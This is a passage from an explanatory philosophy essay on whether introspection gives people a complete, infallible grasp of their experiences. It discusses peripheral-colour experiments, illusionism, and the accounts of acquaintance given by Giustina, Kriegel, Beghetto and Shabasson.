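The smallest circle covers less than 5% of the visual field, and almost a third of the people in that group still noticed nothing. Everyone could see the black-and-white area once the experimenter had pointed it out, so the limits of their eyesight do not explain why they missed it.

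In a second experiment, 20 people who had taken part in the first tried to spot the loss of colour. The researchers varied the circle to find the size at which people noticed the change half the time. The average radius was about 37.5°, close to the display's maximum of 45°. Attention therefore made a large difference, since most people missed the change even with a smaller circle when they were not expecting it.

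### What did the viewers get wrong?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that people's sense of a richly coloured visual world is largely incorrect. On this interpretation, the viewers were aware of little colour away from the centre in the first place. They were wrong about how colourful their experience had been, but they did not miss a dramatic change in it.

Kozuch (2024), in *An embarrassment of richnesses*, points out that failing to notice something does not mean failing to experience it. Perhaps the viewers' experience changed from colour to black and white, but their attention was too narrow for them to notice. If so, they may have been right about how colourful their experience normally is but missed a drastic change in it.

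The viewers might also have noticed the change and forgotten it before anyone asked. Cohen and colleagues think people are unlikely to forget something so striking immediately. But they concede that it may be logically impossible for their experiment to separate these explanations, because it relies on what people can report afterwards.

The brain may instead have supplied the missing colour, in which case the viewers' experience stayed colourful and they were wrong only about the scene. Nautilus' *We're Not So Blind to Detail After All* describes how Cohen and his colleagues tested this idea with pictures whose outer parts they had scrambled or turned black and white. Changes to familiar pictures should be harder to spot if people fill in the outer parts from memory, but easier if familiarity expands what they are aware of.

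A follow-up study favours the second prediction. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) showed participants either part of a scene they had studied or a plain grey image. The participants then turned their heads towards a neighbouring view that had colour only in the centre. Two of the six who had seen the familiar scene noticed the loss of colour, and none of the six who had seen the grey image did. This is slight evidence because the groups were so small.

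Haun's *What is visible across the visual field?* (2021) gives a reason to think that people are right about how colourful ordinary scenes look. He built a computer model that matches human sensitivity to colour and contrast, and applied it to 100 colourful photographs. The model's measures of colour and sharpness differed little between the centre and the outer areas. Outer vision cannot pick up fine detail, but the missing detail need not show up as blur, just as being unable to see bacteria does not make things look blurred. When Haun weakened the model's responses by a quarter to imitate a loss of attention, the strongest colours faded only slightly.

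Haun's model shows what information vision makes available, and he does not claim to have settled what people consciously experience. But the model makes it less certain that people are mistaken when they say the whole scene looks colourful. It also raises the possibility that the people who changed their minds in Schwitzgebel's exercise were right the first time.

Whichever interpretation is correct, the first experiment provides little evidence about introspective acquaintance, because the viewers were exploring a street or watching an orchestra, not attending to their own experience. If their experience did turn black and white around the edges, they missed a change in something they were not introspecting. And a person who does attend to the edges of their vision will usually find colour there, just as a person who opens a fridge to check the light will always find it on. The experiment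 is good evidence that people notice less than they suppose while looking around, but it does not show that they make mistakes when they introspect carefully.

### Is the label always to blame?

Giustina and Kriegel attribute introspective mistakes to labelling, which gives them a reply to Schwitzgebel even when people introspect carefully. To answer his questions, people have to classify their experience, and they might misclassify an experience they are fully aware of. One could object that such judgements depend on awareness of the experience, so mistakes in them count against the awareness too. Giustina and Kriegel answer that the judgements also depend on classification. They predict that awareness is "essentially never the main suspect" and challenge critics to find a case where it is.

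The reply fits some of Schwitzgebel's examples fairly well. The philosophers at the seminar might have had similar experiences of thinking but disagreed about which parts to count as imagery. The husband at the sink might have been aware of a hot, tight feeling and taken it for tiredness. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and asks, "Can't I also err more directly?" Perhaps he can, but his wife's evidence does not show that he did. She may be able to tell from his face that he is angry, but not whether he missed the feeling, mislabelled it or was angry without feeling it.

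The desk is a better example for a critic. People understood the word "clear" from the start, and they changed their minds because they attended differently, not because they had learned a better concept. But if Schwitzgebel's explanation is right, they correctly noticed that each object was clear as they looked at it, then wrongly inferred that everything was clear at once. In that case their awareness presented nothing falsely, but it was incomplete. If they had taken in how the rest of the desk looked while they were looking at the stapler, they would not have needed to infer it.

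Omissions like this are the most promising way to meet Giustina and Kriegel's challenge, because someone who never notices a feature has not mislabeled it. A defender can reply that the person was not introspecting the feature because they were not attending to it. That seems fair for the viewers in the virtual-reality experiment. But combined with the reply about classification, it would let the defender blame every false report on a wrong label and every omission on inattention, so nothing anyone reported could count against their awareness.

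This means that people's record of mistakes cannot support the thesis, though it does not make the thesis false. Similarly, if a witness can testify only through an interpreter who often gets things wrong, a court cannot blame the witness for the false statements, but it cannot conclude that the witness is reliable either. Support would have to come from elsewhere, such as the theory of consciousness that Giustina and Kriegel assume.

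Defenders could make their claim easier to test by saying what counts as attending to a feature before finding out whether the person notices it. Researchers could then ask people to match their experiences with samples instead of describing them, so that the results depended less on word choice. The second virtual-reality experiment is a partial test of this kind, since people were deliberately looking for the loss of colour and still missed it near the edge of the display. But they were attending to the scene rather than to their experience, and the colour disappeared completely for only a second.

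### What would such a grasp be worth?

Awareness never produces a belief by itself, so Giustina and Kriegel need an unusual definition of its reliability. They count it as reliable if, when beliefs that depend partly on it are false, the awareness is mostly not to blame. This definition doesn't account for what awareness leaves out. Schwitzgebel observes that a secretary can be unreliable by doing the job badly or by not doing it at all. Awareness that took in almost nothing about an ache could meet Giustina and Kriegel's definition while falling far short of a complete grasp.

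Giustina and Kriegel admit that they have not quite defeated scepticism about beliefs. They have not shown that people classify their experiences reliably, or therefore that beliefs about experience are generally justified. They still expect most of these beliefs to be true, because applying a concept seems a modest step from an infallible starting point. But that step looks less modest as they attribute more mistakes to it.

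A grasp could be perfect even if it did little to prevent false beliefs, because perfection depends on how well the awareness fits the experience. Someone can hear every note of a song and still misidentify its key. It would be stranger if they could not say whether anyone was singing. Schwitzgebel's plainer questions, such as whether someone is angry or whether their desk looks clear, are more like the question about singing. People already have the concepts they need to answer them, so a lack of concepts does not easily explain why they struggle.

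This is a particular problem for Giustina, who holds that attention makes information about an experience available for reasoning and action. If a person attends fully to how they feel and still cannot tell whether they feel angry, it is hard to believe that all the information about the feeling is available to them. She could say that they have the information but are bad at using it. But then even a perfect grasp would do little to help them understand their own feelings.

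### Reliable about some things

Even Schwitzgebel grants that someone who looks straight at a bright red object in good light is unlikely to be wrong about having a reddish experience, and that people rarely go badly wrong about vivid pains. He objects only to treating these cases as typical. He also thinks people may get some of them right by reasoning from what they know about the world. For example, he knows that his burrito contains cheese, and suspects that this is partly why he judges it to taste cheesy.

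Tim Bayne argues in *Introspective Insecurity* that Schwitzgebel's case for general pessimism falls short, and suggests why some experiences are more elusive than others. He distinguishes scaffolded judgements from freestanding ones. A judgement about how a tomato looks is scaffolded because the person making it is also ready to judge that there is a tomato in front of them. Judgements about the character of an emotion or a thought often lack this kind of support, so they are freestanding and less secure.

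This would explain why people agree about the red object and disagree about thinking. But if people are reliable about how a tomato looks partly because they can judge what is in front of them, their reliability is weaker evidence that they have an excellent grasp of the experience itself. A strong stomach ache may be a better example for a defender of perfect grasp, since people are confident that it hurts without looking at anything outside themselves.

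The philosopher Maja Spener also rejects both extremes. In *Calibrating Introspection*, she says that rejecting introspection altogether as a source of knowledge is not credible, but that it is surprisingly hard to give a principled account of where to trust it. One approach is to look at things people could not do if their introspection were inaccurate. For instance, someone focusing binoculars has to tell whether the view looks blurred, and most people do this easily. This success is evidence about both awareness and classification, because both have to work well enough for the person to turn the dial the right way.

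In *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* (2021), Spener also distinguishes introspective access to experience from introspection as a method of collecting data about it. Someone may have good access but use a poor method. For example, the people who looked straight at each object on their desk used a bad method to find out how the rest of the desk looked. A better method may correct this sort of mistake, but it cannot supply details that people have no access to.

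People can sometimes tell when their judgments are poor. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, asked people to judge how varied the colours were in outer areas of their vision. People did worse when they paid little attention to those areas, but they were also less confident. A patient might likewise be sure that an ache is severe and rightly unsure whether it pulses. The patient's confidence would then be a useful guide for the doctor, but the patient can be right that the ache is severe while taking in only a little of what it is like.

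## Could awareness of an experience be mistaken altogether?

A patient may be unsure whether their ache pulses but still be sure that it feels some way. Illusionists deny that the patient can be sure even of this. They think introspection represents experiences as having phenomenal properties, which supposedly make up what an experience is like, but that nothing has such properties. If they are right, the patient's awareness misrepresents the ache, rather than just missing some details, by presenting it as having a painful feel that nothing has.

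It is hard to believe that awareness of an experience could be mistaken altogether. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, traces this resistance to a tempting idea from Descartes, that people can be wrong about the colour of an object but do not seem able to be wrong about their colour experience. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* quotes the philosopher Galen Strawson, who considers the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim anyone has ever made.

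Keith Frankish, the best-known illusionist, accepts that the patient is in a real state. He thinks introspection responds to that state's physical properties, which he calls quasi-phenomenal, but misrepresents them as phenomenal. *The Realist Dilemma* (Beghetto, 2023) explains that Frankish finds phenomenal properties so hard to fit into a physical account of the world that he would rather explain why people believe in them than explain the properties themselves.

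Introspection might make such a mistake because the mistake is useful. Chalmers (2018) discusses a proposal by Derk Pereboom and others that compares experiences with colours. The visual system has to keep track of which surfaces affect it in similar ways, but has no access to their microscopic structure. It can do this efficiently by representing those surfaces as sharing a simple quality such as redness, whether or not they have it. Introspection might likewise mark similar mental states with simple qualities because it has no access to the brain processes involved.

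Chalmers finds this promising but notes that, while people accept fairly easily that surfaces lack the redness they appear to have, they find it much harder to accept that pains lack painfulness. The illusionist François Kammerer thinks illusionists have to explain this resistance too.

### Why people feel acquainted with their experiences

Part of the explanation may be what Chalmers calls the sense of acquaintance, which he divides into a sense of presentation and a sense of revelation. The sense of presentation is the impression that our experiences are immediately present to us, and it helps explain why people are certain that they have experiences. The sense of revelation is the impression that introspection shows us the full nature of our experiences, which helps explain why they seem irreducible to anything physical.

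Much of the appeal of extending Russell's claim about colour to experiences comes from this sense of acquaintance. Illusionists can agree that people have this sense and say it is part of the illusion. Introspection would then misrepresent both the ache and the patient's relation to it.

Illusionists need to explain this sense without assuming that anyone really is acquainted with phenomenal properties. Some philosophers have tried to explain it as a kind of certainty. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that a system can update its beliefs in response to sensory input more easily if it is completely certain of some propositions about its own states. It can then use these to work out how likely it is that, say, something red is nearby. Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson defend a version in which the certainty is very high but not complete.

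Kammerer, in *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, argues that certainty does not explain this sense of acquaintance. People do not seem completely certain of their experiences, since they sometimes admit to mistakes about them, and some are illusionists. They may be *nearly* certain, but they are also nearly certain of their own names, and that does not give them a sense of acquaintance with their names.

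Kammerer also argues that people can be completely certain of something without feeling acquainted with it. Suppose you woke up totally confident that there was intelligent life on Mars, but with no idea how you knew. You would not feel that the Martians were present to you or that you had any special access to them. Kammerer finds a real parallel in the Capgras delusion, in which people are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One patient admitted that they would find the same story "extremely hard to believe" from someone else. Kammerer concedes that the parallel is imperfect, because an illness might break a link that healthy people have between certainty and the sense of acquaintance.

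His own explanation is that introspection represents experiences as things we know through a special relation. The sense of acquaintance would then be part of the content of introspection, not a conclusion we draw from it. This would explain why the sense persists despite arguments against it, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

If Kammerer is right, people would feel perfectly acquainted with their experiences whether or not they were, so the feeling is poor evidence of acquaintance. But his explanation does not show that they lack it. Someone with a good reason to believe in acquaintance could accept his explanation as an account of how people come to notice their acquaintance with their experiences.

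### Can an experience seem to have a feel that it lacks?

Realists, who believe that phenomenal properties exist, often reply that illusionism is incoherent. They argue that a straight stick can look bent in water, but an ache that seems painful is painful, because its seeming that way is the pain. John Searle wrote that "where consciousness is concerned, the existence of the appearance is the reality". Beghetto uses the name "No-Gap" for the claim that phenomenal properties allow no gap between appearance and reality. *From self-representation to self-acquaintance* similarly calls it absurd to suppose that it only appears to us that things appear to us.

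Frankish answers that "seem" has two meanings. In the phenomenal sense, an ache seems painful when it presents a painful feel. In the epistemic sense, it seems painful when the person who has it is disposed to judge that it is painful. Someone who says that a shop seems to have closed down may be using "seem" in the epistemic sense, since they need not be describing any particular look or feeling.

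Illusionists use the epistemic sense. They mean that introspection disposes the patient to judge that the ache has a painful feel. They do not mean that the patient has an experience that feels exactly like a painful one, since that experience would have the feel that illusionists deny. Frankish thinks realists go wrong by picturing an inner stage, which Daniel Dennett called the Cartesian theatre, where the illusion has to appear.

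No-Gap is therefore ambiguous, as Beghetto points out. It could mean that if a painful feel is phenomenally present, it is real. Illusionists can accept this because they think there are no such feels, just as anyone can accept that all unicorns have horns. Or it could mean that if a person is disposed to judge that they have an experience with a painful feel, they have one. This would refute illusionism, but illusionists have no reason to accept it.

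A realist will say that the patient does more than judge or tend to judge, because the ache *hurts*. Illusionists reply that introspection would dispose the patient to judge exactly that. The realist assumes that the feel is there, while the illusionist assumes that a disposition to judge could explain everything the realist is pointing to. *Against Illusionism* (2016) challenges the illusionist's assumption, arguing that illusionism either collapses into realism or raises a puzzle much like the hard problem of why brain processes give rise to experience, which it was meant to avoid.

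Beghetto thinks illusionists have the advantage in this stand-off. If their theory is even possible, they can say we should prefer it because it requires less revision of our picture of the world. But this can't settle the dispute on its own, because a theory that requires less revision is better only if it explains the same evidence, and realists think painful feels are part of the evidence.

### Can acquaintance prove that its object exists?

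Duncan tries to answer illusionists by appealing to acquaintance itself. As Beghetto presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who introspects an experience is acquainted with its phenomenal properties.
2. Nobody can be acquainted with something that does not exist.
3. So the phenomenal properties of experiences exist.

Duncan adds that this acquaintance is knowledge of things, which does not depend on what the person believes. An illusionist with a stomach ache would know its painfulness in this way even while sincerely believing that no such property exists.

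The second premise is safe, because realists use "acquaintance" for a relation that requires its object to exist. But this makes the first premise harder to establish. Nobody can see an oasis that is not there, but knowing this does not help a traveller work out whether they are seeing an oasis or a mirage. Similarly, an illusionist will say that the patient only *seems* to be acquainted with painfulness, in the epistemic sense of "seems".

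Duncan's argument works better as an account of how realists could know they are right. People can know things they cannot prove to a sceptic. Someone who sees a lemon on the table can know it is there even if they cannot persuade someone who insists they might be dreaming. If the patient really is acquainted with painfulness, they know it, and losing an argument with an illusionist would not change that.

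It is less clear how a theorist could use this knowledge as evidence. Joseph Levine thinks acquaintance is the key to understanding consciousness, but he admits in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) that the view of acquaintance he favours leaves it a mystery how our acquaintance with the contents of experience can provide data for a theory of experience.

### Beghetto's dilemma

A realist might instead show, without assuming No-Gap, that introspection is infallible, and then use this to support No-Gap. Beghetto thinks the most promising basis for this strategy is Giustina's account of primitive introspection, in which a person attends to an experience without classifying it. Because such introspection is direct, nothing between the patient and the ache would distort how the ache appears.

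Illusionists deny that anyone introspects in this way. Giustina argues that people need primitive introspection to acquire their concepts of experiences, but Kammerer thinks a built-in concept of experience would be enough to produce the illusion.

Illusionists can also appeal to apparent mistakes. In an example from Pereboom, much like Churchland's case of the spy, a blindfolded student expects a knife and screams when someone touches him with an icicle. Giustina can again reply that the student felt cold all along and only mislabelled the feeling as pain. But this reply works only if how an experience feels is clearly different from how a person judges it to feel. Illusionists think that for an experience to seem painful is just for a person to be disposed to judge that it is, so they count the student's mistaken judgement as a mistaken appearance.

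Suppose realists insist that primitive introspection is infallible all the same. Beghetto then asks which kind of infallibility they mean.

If primitive introspection is infallible *in practice*, the laws of nature rule out mistakes, but mistakes are possible in some world with different laws. In the same way, a logician might be so skilled that they never made a mistake, although one was conceivable. Beghetto argues that a mistake is conceivable only if the introspective state and the experience are separate things, because a state cannot fail to match itself. The two would then have to be separate in the actual world too. No-Gap would therefore be false, and illusionism would be a coherent possibility that realists could not dismiss.

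If introspection through direct awareness is infallible *in principle*, it could not be mistaken in any possible world. Beghetto thinks that such introspection could not be right either, since there would be no standard it could fail to meet. Giustina argues that someone who has tasted papaya knows something that a person who has never tasted it does not. Beghetto replies that awareness of the taste can make this difference only if there is a correct way for it to present the taste, and therefore an incorrect way too.

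The second horn of the dilemma is weaker. The judgement that 5 + 7 = 12 could not be false, but it is still true. Likewise, an awareness that could not fail to match an experience would still match it. The person who has never tasted papaya can learn something without having been wrong about the taste. They did not know the taste because they had no awareness of it, and someone who ate papaya while distracted might know only part of it.

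This seems the best answer for a realist, and it fits the idea of a complete grasp particularly well. People could fail to grasp an experience completely even if they could never misperceive it. But the answer requires that awareness reveal the taste without determining what the taste is like, since otherwise being right about the taste would be no achievement.

However, the answer shows only that infallible introspection is a coherent idea. Illusionists can agree that primitive introspection would be infallible if it existed, but deny that it exists. Realists need to show that people have it, while illusionists need to show that introspection always works through representations that could be wrong. Pereboom supports the illusionist claim by comparing introspection with perception, but acquaintance theorists reject that comparison.

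### Is the idea of a felt experience incoherent?

In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) tries to break the deadlock by arguing that realism makes no sense. He separates a feeling, such as pain, from the person's awareness of it and knowledge of what it is like. A realist can include both or only one, and can say that the awareness could or could not be wrong. Shabasson thinks every option fails.

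| What a realist includes | Shabasson's objection |
|---|---|
| A feeling, and awareness of it that could be wrong | The feeling makes no difference to what the experience is like. |
| Awareness alone | There is nothing for the awareness to be about. |
| A feeling alone | The feeling would not be like anything for the person. |
| A feeling, and awareness of it that could not be wrong | Nobody can define the feeling without going in a circle. |

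He supports the first objection with an imaginary machine. On one setting, it puts you in an excruciatingly painful state for ten minutes but makes your awareness present the state as highly pleasurable. On the other, it puts you in a pleasurable state that your awareness presents as excruciating. Shabasson bets that you would choose the first setting and would remember those ten minutes as pleasant. If so, what it is like to be in the machine depends only on your awareness, not on the hidden "pain".

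The third objection relies on a choice between two anaesthetics. One prevents pain, while the other allows pain but prevents you from being aware of it. Nobody having knee surgery would care which one they received, so a pain you are completely unaware of does not seem to be a pain at all.

Acquaintance theorists can accept both conclusions. They think people are aware of their pains, and most think this awareness could not be wrong in the way the machine requires. Shabasson's case against them therefore depends on the last objection.

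Shabasson argues that if people are infallibly aware of their experiences, then anyone who has an experience knows that it is one. An experience would then have to be defined as a state that has certain other properties and that the person knows is an experience. Shabasson compares this to defining a cow as an animal that Prince Charles knows is a cow, an example he takes from the philosopher J. A. Burgess. To tell whether Prince Charles knew this, we would first need to find out whether the animal was a cow.

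The definition is circular, but realists do not have to accept it. It requires a person to know *that* their state is an experience, whereas Giustina's primitive introspection is awareness of the state itself. A realist could avoid the circularity by defining an experience as a state with certain other properties of which the person is directly aware.

Even if everyone who had an experience knew that it was one, that knowledge might not be part of what an experience is. Fine's example of Socrates shows that something can be necessarily true of a thing without being part of its essence. So Shabasson has not shown that infallible awareness is incoherent. His machine is a bigger problem for realists who think that awareness of a pain could be wrong.

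### Acquaintance without a guarantee

Kriegel keeps knowledge by acquaintance while giving up the infallible relation that Russell associated with it. He starts with an ordinary mental representation, which can have an object that does not exist, and asks what else it needs in order to count as acquaintance. His conditions are as follows:

1. The representation is accurate, which for Kriegel means that its object exists.
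2. The person could have been in an inaccurate state that they could not tell apart from this one.
3. The state includes a feeling that the object is present.
4. The person is not aware of the object by being aware of something else.
5. The awareness does not depend on any process of applying concepts.

Someone who hears a fridge humming in the next room is acquainted with the hum but not with the fridge. They are aware of the fridge only because they are aware of the hum and recognise it as the sound of a fridge.

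Kriegel thinks the feeling of presence is too basic to define, so he illustrates it with contrasts. A person can imagine a tomato in great detail and see one very badly, but only the tomato they see feels as if it is really there. The object that feels present also has to be the one the state represents. If someone hallucinates a strawberry a yard away, and a friend then puts an identical strawberry in exactly that place, the person hallucinating is still not in touch with the real strawberry.

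One might object that a mere representation cannot put anyone in contact with reality. Suppose two people know there are parrots on campus, one from seeing them and the other from a very reliable friend. The one who saw them seems to have something valuable that the other lacks. Kriegel replies that an accurate representation also relates a person to something real, since it can be accurate only if its object exists. But on his view, unlike Russell's, having the experience does not guarantee that the object exists.

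Kriegel also sees an advantage in giving up the guarantee. He suggests that knowing something is an achievement partly because one could have failed. Fallible acquaintance therefore avoids Beghetto's worry that infallible awareness cannot count as getting anything right.

### Can a fallible grasp be complete?

Kriegel thinks acquaintance would represent its object in the finest possible detail, because it does not involve classifying the object. He uses this to explain how a man named Umberto can find his way to a table in a crowded restaurant. Umberto makes many small adjustments as he passes chairs and people, and probably does not have concepts precise enough to describe them all. If a demon gave someone else exactly the same experience in a restaurant with a slightly different layout, that person would move in the same way but keep bumping into things.

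If awareness of an ache were as detailed as Kriegel suggests, a patient could grasp the ache completely without being infallible. Completeness and perfection depend on how good the patient's grasp actually is, not on whether it could have been worse. A photocopy can reproduce every mark on a page even if the machine sometimes makes bad copies. Similarly, the patient's awareness could match every detail of the ache even though they might have been in an indistinguishable state that failed to match.

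But Kriegel's reason for expecting maximal detail is not enough to establish it. Awareness without concepts might be more detailed than any description and still leave out part of the ache, just as a photograph with limited resolution leaves out part of a scene.

The detail also creates a problem for Kriegel's first condition, which requires only that the ache exists. A representation that presents the exact strength of the pulsing could get that strength wrong, so meeting Kriegel's condition would not be enough for a perfect grasp.

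### What would people lose?

Kriegel developed his account mainly with perception in mind and allows that introspection may be an exception. One objection he considers is that there are independent reasons, such as Giustina's, to think introspective awareness is infallible. He replies that this claim is very controversial, but that his account leaves room for a second, infallible kind of acquaintance in some cases of introspection.

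He also suggests that introspection might work through representations that never go wrong because of how our world happens to be. Beghetto calls this infallibility in practice, and Kriegel's approach makes that horn of the dilemma less threatening. Illusionism would be possible, but the possibility of introspection going wrong in a world with different laws is not a reason to think that it goes wrong in ours. Illusionists would need evidence that it does, such as a convincing argument that phenomenal properties cannot exist in a physical world.

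If introspective acquaintance is fallible in Kriegel's way, the patient loses some assurance, because attending more closely to the ache could not rule out being in an inaccurate state that seemed exactly the same. When their awareness was accurate, it could still be as good as it would be if acquaintance were infallible.

The inaccurate state, however, is difficult to imagine. The patient would have to seem to feel an ache, with a full sense of its presence, while having no ache. Kriegel says that only conscious states can have a feeling of presence, so there would be something it was like to be in this state. If it hurt, the patient would be in pain. If it did not hurt, it is hard to see why the patient could not tell it apart from one that did hurt.

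Shabasson's machine raises the same difficulty. If someone is aware of a pleasurable state as excruciating, that state seems bad enough to count as pain. An illusionist can reply that the person is merely disposed to judge that they are in pain. Kriegel cannot easily say the same, because his account relies on a feeling of presence that is itself part of what an experience is like. He therefore has good reason to treat awareness of whether something hurts as an exception.

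The exception may not cover every detail. It is much easier to imagine an ache whose pulsing seems slightly stronger than it is, or seems regular when one beat comes late. The patient would be right that it hurt but wrong about its strength or rhythm, and their awareness might not reveal the mistake. Infallible acquaintance with painfulness would therefore not be enough for a perfect grasp of a particular ache, because that also requires getting the strength and timing of each beat right.
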